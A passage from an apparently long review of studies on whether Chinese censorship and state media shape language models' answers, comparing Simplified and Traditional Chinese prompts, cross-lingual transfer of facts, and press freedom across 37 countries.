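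### "Tell me about" 1,638 subjects

Ahmed and colleagues ran the largest comparison of the two scripts. Between November 2024 and January 2025, they tested seven American models: GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Sonnet, and Llama 3.2. Every prompt had the form "Tell me about X". They used this open wording because the answer a model picks from a list often reveals little about what it would write freely.

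There were 1,147 sensitive subjects:

- 582 keywords from lists that trigger censorship on Chinese platforms, including 206 critical of the government, 130 connected with its leaders and institutions, and 149 sexual terms;
- 500 people from a US congressional commission's database of political prisoners in China;
- 65 subjects that the team chose itself, such as Taiwan, Buddhism and Donald Trump.

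The control was a set of 491 random nouns, from which the team had removed anything political. Each model answered every prompt ten times in each script, because its answers vary between attempts.

When asked about Tiananmen Square in Simplified Chinese, ChatGPT gave the size of the square and mentioned "famous student protests in 1989". The Traditional answer added that the authorities had used troops against the demonstrators and caused many casualties. On the Uyghurs, the Simplified answer mentioned "some tense relations" with Han Chinese, while the Traditional one described camps and accused the government of genocide. These are chosen examples, so the case depends on the measurements.

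### Four measures, including one of hedging

The team first counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot". It then removed the refusals, converted the remaining answers to Simplified Chinese, and measured them in three ways.

To measure hedging, it used a small language model that gives each text a positive, a negative and a neutral score. The "opinion" of an answer is

opinion = positive score + negative score.

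The three scores normally add up to one, so an answer that scores 0.5 positive, 0.2 negative and 0.3 neutral has an opinion score of 0.7. A lower average opinion score in Simplified would suggest that the model gives more guarded answers in that script.

This measures hedging only indirectly, because it captures an answer's tone rather than how firmly the answer commits to a claim. "The army fired on the crowd" is a firm statement, but it scores low on opinion because its tone is flat. An answer that warmly praises a leader and then harshly criticises him scores high, even if it never reaches a conclusion. But the measure can be applied to thousands of answers, and it separates hedging from slant, which the win rates in the last section could not do.

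The third measure was CensorshipDetector, a classifier that the team built to tell censored from uncensored Chinese. The team trained it on the two encyclopedias that Yang and Roberts had compared, using 587,819 articles from Baidu Baike as censored examples and articles from Chinese Wikipedia as uncensored ones. They kept a fifth of the articles for testing, and the classifier labelled 99.98 per cent of those correctly. The score may be this high only because the classifier learned to recognise each encyclopedia's house style.

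News articles were a harder test. CensorshipDetector labelled 2,803 of 3,007 Chinese state media articles as censored and 1,769 of 2,032 articles from the Chinese edition of the *New York Times* as uncensored, an overall accuracy of 91 per cent, so what it learned applies beyond encyclopedias. But the two groups of articles also differ in style, subjects and probably vocabulary, so the classifier may partly be recognising mainland writing in general. Testing it on football reports from the mainland and Taiwan would help check this.

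Finally, the team trained separate embeddings on the answers in each script and measured how closely the subjects were associated with 70 positive and 70 negative adjectives. It treated weaker associations in Simplified Chinese as a sign of censorship.

### More neutral in Simplified

The average opinion score on sensitive subjects was lower for prompts in Simplified Chinese than in Traditional Chinese for every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The difference was statistically significant for both GPT models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash.

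The direction of the sentiment is stronger evidence. Every model except, again, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote more positively about government-related subjects in Simplified Chinese and about dissidents in Traditional Chinese. Neither the amount of text nor the number of tokens obviously explains these opposite shifts. Differences in what people write about these subjects could explain them, though those differences could exist without censorship.

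The team also wrote the prompts in English and asked the model to reply in one script or the other, which separates the language of the question from the language of the answer. Llama 3.2 often failed to follow the instruction (975 times for Traditional and 22 for Simplified), partly because it wrote Chinese in Latin letters. The other models nearly always complied.

Ahmed and colleagues conclude that prompting in English reduced the bias in most models, especially as measured by CensorshipDetector, but didn't remove it. But for hedging, six models had significantly lower opinion scores in Simplified when prompted in English, compared with four when prompted in Chinese. A user who asks in English for a Simplified answer therefore can't count on getting a franker one than if they had asked in Chinese. The instruction to use Simplified also suggests a mainland reader, so this test doesn't rule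 out that models adapt their answers to their audience.

The table counts the models, out of seven, for which each measure differed significantly between the scripts.

| Measure | Chinese prompts, sensitive subjects | Chinese prompts, neutral nouns | English prompts, sensitive subjects | English prompts, neutral nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 6 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Opinion | 4 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
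| CensorshipDetector | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Embeddings | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Total out of 28 | 17 | 8 | 15 | 13 |

### How well the result holds up

The totals support the team's view that sensitive subjects produce more differences than neutral ones, but much of that support depends on refusals, the hardest of the four measures to interpret. With Chinese prompts, the seven models together refused 9,835 times in Traditional and 7,850 times in Simplified. If censored text made models refuse, refusals should be more common in Simplified. Gemini 1.5 Flash accounts for most of the difference, and only GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro refused more often in Simplified.

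The team nevertheless counted a significant difference in either direction as potential evidence of censorship bias, reasoning that a developer may have trained the model's safety behaviour differently in the two scripts. That is plausible, but the difference would then come from post-training, not from censored web text. Sexual terms drew more refusals than any other category, and American companies have their own reasons to block them.

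With refusals excluded, the Chinese prompts produced 11 significant differences out of 21 on sensitive subjects and 7 on neutral nouns. The English prompts produced 9 on sensitive subjects and 11 on neutral nouns.

Oddly, CensorshipDetector labelled almost none of the two Claude models' Simplified answers as censored, but a substantial share of their Traditional ones. On this measure, the team tested only for more censored answers in Simplified, so it recorded the reversal as no evidence of bias. The paper suggests that Anthropic's models were the least affected. It seems at least as likely that the classifier was responding to something else in Claude's writing, such as an encyclopedic style. If so, its results for the other models are less certain too.

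Another possible objection is that Ahmed and colleagues ran 56 tests on sensitive subjects without correcting for their number. At the usual threshold of 0.05, about three of 56 tests will come out significant by chance. They reply that most of their tests on sensitive subjects were significant, far more than chance would produce, and they publish every p-value so that others can apply a correction. The reply is a good one, since even the strict Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, leaves 24 of the 32 significant results on sensitive subjects. But it also leaves ten of the 21 on neutral nouns, so chance doesn't explain those either.

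The p-values may still make the results look more certain than they are. They seem to treat every answer as independent, although ten answers to the same prompt are bound to resemble one another.

The team accepts that it knows too little about the models' training to be sure what causes the gap. It acknowledges that cultural differences and the amount of text in each script may contribute, and that people outside China also write in Simplified Chinese. It argues that the larger number of differences on sensitive subjects suggests censorship is the cause, and that the gap matters to users whatever produced it. The point about users is fair, but a developer who wants to fix the gap needs to know its cause.

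### Subtracting the ordinary gap

Counting significant results is a poor way to use the neutral set as a control, because it is less than half the size of the sensitive set, so a gap of the same size is less likely to reach significance there. It is better to measure the gap in each set and subtract one from the other. The opinion scores in this example are invented.

| | Traditional | Simplified | Gap |
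|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive subjects | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| Neutral nouns | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.03 |
| Remainder | | | 0.07 |

The model writes slightly more neutrally (by 0.03) in Simplified than in Traditional Chinese about ordinary subjects such as teapots and rivers. If the same difference applies to sensitive subjects, it accounts for 0.03 of the 0.10 difference found there, and the other 0.07 is specific to those subjects.

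The remainder is less certain than either gap alone. If each gap has a margin of error of 0.02, the margin for the remainder is √(0.02² + 0.02²), or about 0.03, so a remainder of 0.07 is still clearly above zero. Suppose instead that the gap on sensitive subjects is 0.04 with a margin of 0.03, and the gap on neutral nouns is 0.03 with a margin of 0.045. Although only the first gap is statistically significant, these results are not good evidence that the two kinds of subject differ, because the remainder is just 0.01, with a margin of about 0.054.

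Even a clear remainder does not prove censorship, because the ordinary gap may not be equally large for both kinds of subject. People in Taiwan would probably write more critically about the Communist Party than people on the mainland even if both could write freely, but they have no reason to disagree about neutral subjects such as teapots. The remainder therefore includes differences of opinion as well as the effects of removal and flooding. Political subjects with no connection to China would be a closer control, because they involve opinions but give Chinese censors less reason to interfere.

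### Propaganda in answers to ordinary questions

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1*, looked for unprompted Chinese state propaganda in language models' answers. They took 1,200 news stories collected in Taiwan and had a model turn each one into a general question without names, places or dates. For example, a story about factory layoffs would become a question about the social effects of layoffs. They put the questions to DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini-high in Simplified Chinese, Traditional Chinese and English. GPT-4o labelled an answer as propaganda if it found even a weak sign of any of five features, such as official slogans or one-sided sourcing.

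| Answers labelled as propaganda | Simplified | Traditional | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini-high | 58 (4.83%) | 19 (1.58%) | 2 (0.17%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82 (6.83%) | 29 (2.42%) | 1 (0.08%) |

Both models received the label about three times as often in Simplified as in Traditional. For o3-mini-high, the rate was highest on questions about international relations, where about 15 of 90 answers were labelled in Simplified and five in Traditional. The overall numbers are small, but a difference of 58 to 19 on the same questions is very unlikely to be due to chance. The American model's ratio was nearly the same as the Chinese model's, which suggests that Chinese regulation of developers is not the only cause.

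The design is less controlled than that of Ahmed and colleagues, however. A model translated the questions into Simplified, so their wording may have changed along with the characters. GPT-4o also judged the answers in their original scripts, and it may more readily treat Simplified text as propaganda. One person checked a sample of the labels and mostly agreed with them, but presumably saw the scripts too. Converting every answer to the same script before judging would be an easy improvement. The study also had no separate set of neutral questions.

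In an earlier and much smaller study, *Unveiling Language-Driven Political Stances in Large Language Models*, Lin and Fan (2024) asked eight small open models, in Simplified and Traditional Chinese, whether they agreed with 20 statements about China and Taiwan. The only American model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, sided with Beijing on three statements in both scripts. The other seven models, four from China and three from Taiwan, all did so more often in Simplified, some by only one statement. Twenty statements are too few to rule out a modest gap in Llama, but its result is a reason not to assume that every model has one.

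### The same statement in two scripts

The benchmark of 17 models did not include questions in Simplified Chinese, but in it Ko predicted that such questions would bring even Western models closer to Beijing's position. Ko's October 2026 study tested this prediction on Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, an open model from the American company NVIDIA, using a version compressed to run on a personal computer.

The test used pairs of opposing statements. One statement in each pair matched Taiwan's constitutional position or the historical record, and the other matched Beijing's position. Ko wrote the Simplified version by converting the characters and changing nothing else. The model had to say whether each statement was true, and Ko read off the probability that it gave to "yes". The score for a pair is

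score = P(yes to Taiwan's side) − P(yes to Beijing's side).

The score runs from +1, for a model whose answers always favor Taiwan, to −1, for one whose answers always favor Beijing. The subtraction also cancels much of a model's general tendency to answer "yes".

| Subject | Pairs | Traditional | Simplified | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan's status | 16 | +0.58 | +0.05 | +0.57 |
| The 1989 crackdown | 3 | +0.34 | +0.20 | +0.43 |
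| Japan, New Zealand, South Korea | 3 | +0.96 | +0.94 | +0.99 |

On Taiwan, the gap between the scripts was 0.53, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.35 to 0.73. Subtracting the gap of 0.02 on the other countries leaves 0.51. For the statement "Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China", the probability of "yes" was 0.91 in Simplified and 0.06 in Traditional. The Traditional and English averages were almost the same, so the script affects this model's answers much more than the choice between Chinese and English does.

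The control questions show that the model has no general difficulty with Simplified. But they are very easy and cover undisputed facts, such as whether Japan is a country, and scores near the maximum in both scripts leave little room for a gap to appear. Statements about Kosovo or Western Sahara would better test whether the model becomes less certain in Simplified about contested territory in general.

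The model's answers also depended on what Taiwan was called. When Ko replaced "Taiwan" with "the Republic of China (Taiwan)" in the statement that it is part of the People's Republic, the probability of "yes" in Simplified fell from 0.91 to 0.23. Ko suggests that mainland writers constantly repeat that Taiwan is part of China but have little reason to mention the Republic of China in this way, since Beijing holds that it ceased to exist in 1949. The model may therefore have learned a stock phrase more than a political position, as one would expect from flooding. The official name could also signal a Taiwanese source, much as Traditional characters do. Across all 16 pairs, the new wording raised the scores in both scripts but left a gap of 0.49 between them.

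The web text that Ko sampled from FineWeb-2 fits this explanation. Among documents that mention Taiwan, 14.5 per cent of those in Simplified and 3.9 per cent of those in Traditional contained at least one of Beijing's characteristic terms, such as "Taiwan authorities". Terms that treat Taiwan as a state, such as the name of its legislature, appeared in 4.5 per cent of the Simplified documents and 11.4 per cent of the Traditional ones. The difference in the use of Beijing's terms was almost as large on general domains such as .com. However, most of the documents contained none of these terms, and FineWeb-2 is not the corpus NVIDIA used to train the model.

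Post-training could also explain the gap. When Ko asked in Chinese whether the model supported Taiwan's independence, it usually replied only that NVIDIA researchers had trained it, and it wrote this in Simplified even when the question was in Traditional. That reply is very unlikely to come from ordinary web pages. NVIDIA's documentation lists post-training data that the company generated with Chinese models, including Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot's Kimi K3. Kimi K3 also has a large script gap. On a related benchmark that Ko cites, it passed all ten questions about Taiwan's sovereignty in Traditional and only one in Simplified. Bolt might have learned its gap from answers like these instead of from the web. Running the same pairs on a version of the model saved before post-training would help separate the two explanations.

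## Whether facts missing in one language are supplied by another

Text that censors delete in China often survives elsewhere. Suppose censors have removed all mention of an event from the mainland Chinese web, but English-language newspapers covered it heavily. If a model trained on both can describe the event when asked in Chinese, the deletion has very little effect on Chinese-speaking users. Otherwise, Chinese censors can keep facts from anyone who uses an American chatbot in Chinese, including people in Singapore or Toronto.

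### How many pages a fact needs

Models seldom learn a fact from a single mention. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) reports that models answered a question correctly more often when more training documents contained both its subject and its answer. The researchers counted these documents by using software to identify the people, places and things in each one. They also found evidence that the link is causal. Larger models did better on rarely mentioned facts, but the researchers estimated that the models of the time would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions with little support in the training text.

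Censors deleted 13 per cent of the posts in King and colleagues' 2011 collection, concentrating on particular events. A few facts may therefore lose nearly all their Chinese pages, while most lose hardly any. Random deletion at the same rate would hardly matter to any single fact.

How far English pages can make up for this depends on how much a page in one language helps with a question in another. As a rough picture,

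useful pages = Chinese pages + *k* × English pages,

where *k* would be 1 if language made no difference and 0 if the model kept its languages completely apart. For an event with 20 Chinese pages and 5,000 English ones, a *k* of 0.1 gives 520 useful pages, compared with 20 if *k* is zero. For an event with no English pages, *k* is irrelevant.

### How a fact might cross from English to Chinese

A language model processes questions in Chinese and English with the same weights, which convert the words into long lists of numbers before producing an answer. If "Who is Gao Yu?" produces similar lists in the two languages, the model can use what it learned about her in English to answer in Chinese. *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance* (Piratla, Jain and colleagues, 2025) cites growing evidence that models represent much of their knowledge in this language-neutral way.

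English may also serve as a bridge between languages. Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, cite research suggesting that models sometimes process other languages internally through English. They also examined the reasoning that two of Google's Gemini models write before answering. On factual questions in 12 languages, about 95 per cent of this reasoning was in English, although they never saw a model begin by translating the whole question.

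Names probably make it harder for a model to carry facts from one language to another. "Gao Yu" in Latin letters could be several Chinese names, so a model has to connect the journalist in English reports with the right two characters. It presumably learns this from pages that give both forms of the name, or from Chinese pages that tell the same story. Censors remove many of those Chinese pages, which may leave the model with fewer facts in Chinese and also make it harder to connect the Chinese name to the facts in English.

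Shared tokens are another possible route. Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2023), in *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, had three families of small models rank about ten possible answers to each of several thousand questions, in up to 53 languages. They measured how similar the rankings were between two languages:

consistency = Σ *w*ⱼ × (share of the top *j* answers that the two languages have in common).

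The weights *w*ⱼ add up to one and shrink by a factor of about 2.7 at each step, so agreement on the first choice counts most. With three possible answers, the weights are roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If a model ranks Apple, Microsoft and Nintendo in that order in English but puts Microsoft ahead of Apple in Greek, the shares are 0, 1 and 1, and the consistency is 0.33.

Average consistency was low for every model, and only 25 per cent for BLOOM-3b, an open model with three billion parameters. In the BLOOM family, a fivefold increase in size added two percentage points. Across pairs of languages, consistency correlated strongly with the share of tokens the two languages had in common (0.61 to 0.74), which is low for Chinese and English. It correlated more weakly with how closely the languages were related (0.28 to 0.40).

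Qi and colleagues also edited BLOOM-3b's weights to insert false facts in English, such as that Steve Jobs worked for Microsoft. The edited model then ranked Microsoft above Apple in Spanish and Vietnamese too, but not in Hungarian and Greek, the two languages with low consistency with English. The other five insertions followed the same pattern. Six facts in one small model are thin evidence, but they show that a change in English can spread to some languages but largely not to others.

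Consistency is an imperfect measure of whether a model transfers knowledge between languages. A model that makes the same mistake in both languages scores as well as one that answers correctly in both. The questions also covered well-known facts, which a model may have learned separately in each language.

### Disputed territories

Another early test covered a subject with plenty of relevant text in every language. *This Land is {Your, My} Land* (Li, Haider and Callison-Burch, 2023) tested how models answered questions about 251 disputed territories from memory. GPT-4 named the country that controls a territory 76.9 per cent of the time when asked in that country's language, but 63.2 per cent of the time when asked in the other claimants' languages. Two of the three researchers later reused the questions in the retrieval experiment with state media.

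A short instruction telling GPT-4 to answer as a United Nations peacekeeper reduced the difference from about 14 points to 7. Telling it to answer as a citizen of the country whose language the researchers were using raised the difference to 20.

When asked about Taiwan without an assigned role, GPT-4 named the Republic of China in both Simplified and Traditional characters. When assigned either of two roles, it named the People's Republic in Simplified and the Republic of China in Traditional. The model could therefore produce both answers in Simplified, and the role instruction affected which one it gave. A wrong or one-sided answer in one language doesn't show that the model lacks the other answer.

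### Facts found in only one Wikipedia

Testing whether a model transfers knowledge between languages requires facts that probably appeared in only one language in its training data. To find such facts, *ECLeKTic* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025) used the July 2023 editions of Wikipedia in 12 languages, including Chinese. It sampled 100 articles from each edition with no counterpart in the other 11, such as the German page about Tobias Meister, the actor who usually dubs Brad Pitt. A model wrote a question and answer from the opening of each article, and people checked these and the translations. This left 384 questions, 35 of them from Chinese articles, each in all 12 languages.

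The method assumes that a subject with no Wikipedia article in a language is also rare on the rest of the web in that language. This won't always be true, so some answers that seem to come from text in another language may have come from other web pages in the language of the question.

ECLeKTic has two scores. Overall success is the share of cases in which the model answers correctly both in the source language, in which the article was written, and in the language being tested. The transfer score counts only the questions that the model answered correctly in the source language, and gives the share of these that it also answered correctly in the other languages. In the first round of tests, Gemini 2.0 Pro had the highest overall success, at 41.6 per cent, with a transfer score of 65.0 per cent. GPT-4o had the highest transfer score, at 67.0 per cent. Google Research's post on the benchmark,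 *ECLeKTic*, later reported overall success of 52.6 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Bajpai and colleagues tested newer models and found a flaw in the transfer score. Suppose a model gets every question right half the time, whatever the language. It treats all languages equally. But after a correct answer in German, it has only an even chance of being right in Chinese, so its transfer score is 50. To avoid this, the team asked each question ten times in each language and fitted the line

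share correct in the other languages = *m* × share correct in the source language.

They call *m*, written here as a percentage, the Hardness Adjusted Transfer (HAT) score. The model in this example would score 100.

| Model | Transfer score | HAT score | Correct in the other languages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78.0 | 84.6 | 60.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.0 | 74.7 | 44.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67.0 | 73.5 | 45.2 |
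| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.0 | 81.7 | 44.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.0 | 82.2 | 25.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 58.8 | 63.8 | 19.8 |

Gemini 3 Flash has a much higher transfer score than Gemini 2.5 Flash, but their HAT scores differ by only three points, which is within the margin of error. Most of the apparent progress came from knowing more facts, or knowing them more reliably, in the source language. Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy was 10.3 points lower in the other languages than in the source language, and Gemini 3 Flash's was 8.0 points lower. For both models, the change of language accounts for only about a fifth of the wrong answers in the other languages, and they would mostly have got the rest wrong in the source language too.

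Across all 20 models tested, the average HAT score on ECLeKTic was lower between languages with different scripts (61.7) than between languages that share one (79.1). Script made little difference on tests of mathematics and general academic knowledge. Bajpai and colleagues suggest that it matters more for recalling facts because the model has to match names between languages. If the average of 61.7 applies to English and Chinese, a typical model that always gets a fact right in English will get it right in Chinese about six times in ten. The newest models may do better, since these tests date from June 2026 and included some very small models.

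ECLeKTic is an easier test than censored facts would be, because each of its subjects had a public article in one language and no government was trying to keep those subjects out of the others.

### Never learned, or learned and not produced

A model that gives a wrong answer in Chinese may never have learned the fact, or it may have learned it, perhaps in English, but fail to produce it in Chinese. The two failures look the same to a user. Only more text, in training or through a web search, can help with the first, while changing the question may be enough for the second.

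Goldman and colleagues looked for the second kind of failure by giving Gemini 2.0 Flash hints. Its overall success rate was 34.5 per cent with no hint and 35.3 per cent when they told it to use its knowledge of other languages. Naming the source language raised the rate to 41.4 per cent, and adding the title of the original article raised it to 47.4 per cent. The last gain is hard to interpret because a title can give away the answer, for example to a question about who dubs Brad Pitt. But the name of a language gives away much less, so the model had probably learned at least some of the facts it failed to produce without hints.

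Piratla and colleagues argue that when a model answers correctly in one language but not in another, its answers in the second language are usually unsteady rather than consistently wrong. For example, they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash a question from a Hindi article about when an organisation called Kreeda Bharati was established. The model gave the right year, 1992, in Hindi, but various years in other languages. A model with no knowledge of the organisation could have guessed almost any year, but these answers clustered around 1992.

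Asking a model the same question repeatedly helps to separate the two cases. If it answers correctly four times in ten and scatters the other six answers among many wrong ones, the right answer will win a vote over enough attempts. But if those six are all the same wrong answer, more attempts make that answer more certain to win. The team asked five models each question ten times in every language. For about 90 per cent of ECLeKTic questions, the combined answers in the source language and the other languages were too similar to tell apart. Voting and similar methods raised transfer scores by up to 12 points.

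This is encouraging for facts that are merely scarce in Chinese, but less so for facts that a government disputes, because official text repeats one version. A model that has learned that version will tend to give the same wrong answer every time.

The most thorough method for separating the two failures comes from Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To find out whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article up to the point where the fact appears and had it supply what came next, by continuing the text or answering a question. To count as knowing the fact, the model also had to answer four questions without the article. Two of these reversed the fact, for example asking which band first played at a certain club instead of where the band first played.

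GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts but failed to recall a quarter to a third of those without reasoning first. Reasoning recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that such models had stored but not directly recalled, and at most 20 per cent of those they had not stored. Models also answered the reversed questions less accurately when they had to produce the answer themselves, but not when they chose from four options.

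Scarcity mostly affected recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5 per cent of facts from the most-read fifth of articles and 94.5 per cent from the least-read fifth. It directly recalled 84.6 per cent of the stored facts from the most-read articles and 63.3 per cent of those from the least-read. For large models, then, a fact that appears on few pages may become hard to recall well before it is missing altogether. But even the least-read of these facts was in Wikipedia, which developers usually include in training, an advantage that a post deleted from a mainland forum after three hours does not have.

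Calderon and colleagues' tests would work for a censored fact, although their study didn't compare languages. If a model fails when asked in Chinese, the tester can ask again in English. A correct answer shows that the model learned the fact. If it fails again, the tester can offer four possible answers in each language, or give it the opening of an English news report to complete. If the model succeeds at either, that suggests it learned the fact but can't readily recall it. If it fails every test, it probably never learned the fact, though no test of this kind can prove that.

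Post-training makes it harder to tell why a fact is missing. In Ahmed and colleagues' example, ChatGPT mentioned the 1989 protests in Simplified Chinese but mentioned the use of troops only in Traditional, so it had clearly learned about the troops. It may have had trouble recalling this in Simplified, or post-training may have made it more cautious when writing for readers of that script. If voting or asking it to choose between options brings the fact out, recall was probably the problem. A refusal to choose suggests that post-training was the cause.

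### Two events

Suppose that workers strike at a Chinese factory that makes parts for a foreign carmaker. Censors delete nearly all the Chinese posts about it, but foreign newspapers report it for weeks, leaving about 5,000 English pages and 20 Chinese ones. In the same month, residents of a county town block a road to stop a waste incinerator. They write 300 posts about it in Chinese, censors delete every one within a day, and no foreign journalist hears of it. The evidence so far suggests these results:

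| Test | Factory strike | Incinerator protest |
|---|---|---|
| Ask in Chinese | Right some of the time, with details that vary | A guess, or no knowledge of the event |
| Ask in English | Usually right | The same as in Chinese |
| Let the model reason first, in Chinese | Right more often | No real change |
| Offer four answers, in Chinese | Well above 25% correct | About 25% correct |
| Supply a report of the event | Right | Right |

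The recognition test needs many questions. With 20 questions about the incinerator and four options each, random guessing should give about five correct answers and has only a 4 per cent chance of giving nine or more. Models can also score above chance by choosing the most plausible option. A tester can measure this effect by asking similar questions about protests that took place after the model's training data ends.

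The model's gap on the strike is fairly easy to find because its answers in Chinese and English differ. Its answers about the protest are equally uninformed in both languages, so a paired-prompt audit would report no problem. A transfer score would leave the protest out because it counts only facts that the model can state in the source language.

The tester must also know that the protest happened, which is difficult when the only accounts of it are gone. Even then, a model's failure to answer questions about it proves little, because models lack information about most small events in small towns. To show that censorship made a difference, a researcher would need to compare events whose accounts were deleted with similar events that censors left alone, matched by place, date and the number of people who wrote about them. If a model gave correct answers about far more of the uncensored events,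 deletion would be the most likely reason.

King and colleagues' 2011 collection could supply both sets, since it includes events that censors suppressed heavily and events they hardly touched. But many people discussed these events, so foreign newspapers probably covered quite a few of them. Smaller events would be harder to find but more likely to be missing from a model.

### When the official account fills the gap

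There is almost no Chinese text about the factory strike. But the state often publishes its own version of events, as it did in the first weeks of COVID-19. The training data then contains two competing accounts, and a model's answer can follow either one.

Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Where's Waldo?*, compared how models handle facts that are missing from an English document with how they handle facts that the document contradicts. They collected facts that appeared in French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali Wikipedia but not in the matching English article, and kept only those that were too recent for a model to have learned in training and that it couldn't guess. Each model received both articles and a question, in English or in the other language. In a second version of the test, the researchers altered the English article to contradict the other one, for example by changing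 a date or a name.

When the English article lacked the fact, the five larger commercial models, including GPT-5.5, used the article in the other language about equally well whichever language the question was in. Three small open models were 12 to 18 percentage points less accurate when asked in English. But when the articles contradicted each other, the models strongly tended to follow the one in the language of the question, so users who asked the same question in two languages got different facts.

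When Goldman and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash the original article in its source language, overall success rose to 94.3 per cent. If the same holds for Chinese questions about facts missing from Chinese pages, which the team didn't test, a chatbot that searches in several languages could make up for removal, perhaps much more easily than for flooding. Bajpai and colleagues consider recall without search less important in practice, since search is easily available. That is reasonable for most subjects, but a search engine that receives a Chinese query may return only Chinese pages, and for a censored event those pages are either missing or official.

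These experiments do not show how a model answers when its training data contained both accounts. In that case too, a question in Chinese probably gets an answer closer to the Chinese account, since scripted news changed Llama 2's answers more in Chinese than in English.

### Dissidents and smaller languages

These tests measure how well ordinary facts transfer between languages. None of the teams chose facts because a state had censored them. Ahmed and colleagues asked models about 500 Chinese political prisoners but didn't check whether the answers were correct. Pan and Xu counted inaccurate answers to political questions when comparing Chinese and foreign models. To tell whether a model lacks a fact or just doesn't state it, a researcher would have to ask each question in Chinese and English, first openly and then with possible answers to choose from. The 500 prisoners would make a good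 test because the answers could be checked against the US congressional commission's database.

Facts learned in other languages probably transfer less well to Uyghur and Tibetan than to Chinese. ECLeKTic includes neither language, so its scores don't measure this directly. Both use scripts that share almost nothing with English, and evidence from other languages suggests that this weakens transfer. Both also have little text online, and state outlets from various countries publish more than a sixth of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb-2. A model could therefore have learned a good deal in English about the detention camps in Xinjiang and still describe them poorly, or in official terms, when asked in Uyghur.

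## Comparisons across countries

Most of the evidence on slant so far concerns China. If state control of the media changes what models write, the effect should also appear in other countries and be stronger where the press is less free. Waight and colleagues tested this in the last of their six studies.

### Thirty-seven countries with languages of their own

The study included only countries that are home to at least 70 per cent of the world's speakers of their official language, because their governments could plausibly dominate the text in that language. A model answering a question in Turkmen draws mostly on text from Turkmenistan, whereas one answering a question in Spanish about Cuba also draws on text from Spain, Mexico and Argentina, which the Cuban government does not control.

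A government can control more of the text in a language when a larger share of its speakers live in that government's country. As a rough illustration, suppose that all speakers write the same amount and that the government controls 90 per cent of what people in its country write. It would then control 72 per cent of the text in that language if 80 per cent of the speakers lived there, but only 9 per cent if 10 per cent did.

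The language also had to appear in Common Crawl, and GPT-4o had to handle it well enough. The team tested GPT-4o's ability by having it translate 108 questions from English into each language and back, then comparing the results with the originals. Thirty-seven countries met all the conditions. They do not include China, which the team had already studied in depth, or Russia, presumably because so many Russian speakers live elsewhere.

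To measure press freedom, the team averaged the 2022 and 2023 scores from the World Press Freedom Index, published annually by the campaign group Reporters Without Borders. They chose those years because the models' training data ran up to 2023.

| Press freedom | Score | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 85–100 | Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Lithuania, Norway, Sweden |
| Satisfactory | 70–85 | Czechia, Iceland, Italy, Latvia, South Africa |
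| Problematic | 55–70 | 16 countries, including Brazil, Hungary, Japan and Ukraine |
| Difficult | 40–55 | Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Thailand, Uzbekistan |
| Very serious | 0–40 | India, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Türkiye, Turkmenistan, Vietnam |

In early 2025 the team adapted the questions from its Chinese–English audit and put them to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet. Each model answered 4,941 questions about the 37 countries, roughly 134 per country, in both English and the local language. A model judge then picked the answer more favourable to the country.

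For the countries with the least press freedom, the judge tended to pick the local-language answer as the more favourable one. For the freest countries, the two Claude models showed almost no difference between languages, while the GPT models' answers tended to be less favourable in the local language than in English. The team reports replicating the result in 2026 on the newest models then available.

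Questions about political leaders showed a much weaker pattern, especially for Claude. The team thinks this is because Claude avoids judging politicians. The choice of leaders may also have contributed. For most countries, the list contained two government leaders and two opposition leaders, and state media have no reason to flatter the opposition.

### Placebo countries and other baselines

The models might simply write more favourably about everything in some languages. To test this, the team also asked them about the United States and China in each of the 37 languages. If the theory is right, answers to these placebo questions should not be linked to press freedom in the country where the language is spoken, and the team generally found no link. However, answers about China were somewhat more favourable in the languages of less free countries than in English, perhaps because those countries'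 media are friendlier to China.

English is also an imperfect baseline, because people who write in English may sympathise more with free countries. The team therefore repeated the test on a random 30 per cent of the questions, replacing English with Spanish and then with Chinese. Spanish gave similar results. Chinese was a harder test, because Chinese state media defend other authoritarian governments, which should make answers in Chinese friendlier to those governments too. The pattern held for three of the four models but not for Claude Sonnet.

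The Spanish baseline also helps test whether hedging explains the pattern, which the Chinese–English audits could not rule out. If models answered more vaguely in every language except English, Turkmenistan would look better and Sweden worse, so hedging alone could produce the whole pattern. The placebo questions don't exclude this, because equal vagueness in all 37 languages would make China look better in all of them, with no link to press freedom. But if Turkish and Spanish answers were equally vague, comparing them would remove the effect, and the pattern remained when Spanish was the baseline.

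Models may hedge most in languages with very little text, such as Turkmen. Asking them about Turkmenistan in Icelandic would be a simple test. If this hedging is the cause, their answers should be more favorable to Turkmenistan in Icelandic than in English, even though its government has no influence over Icelandic newspapers.

### What else varies with press freedom

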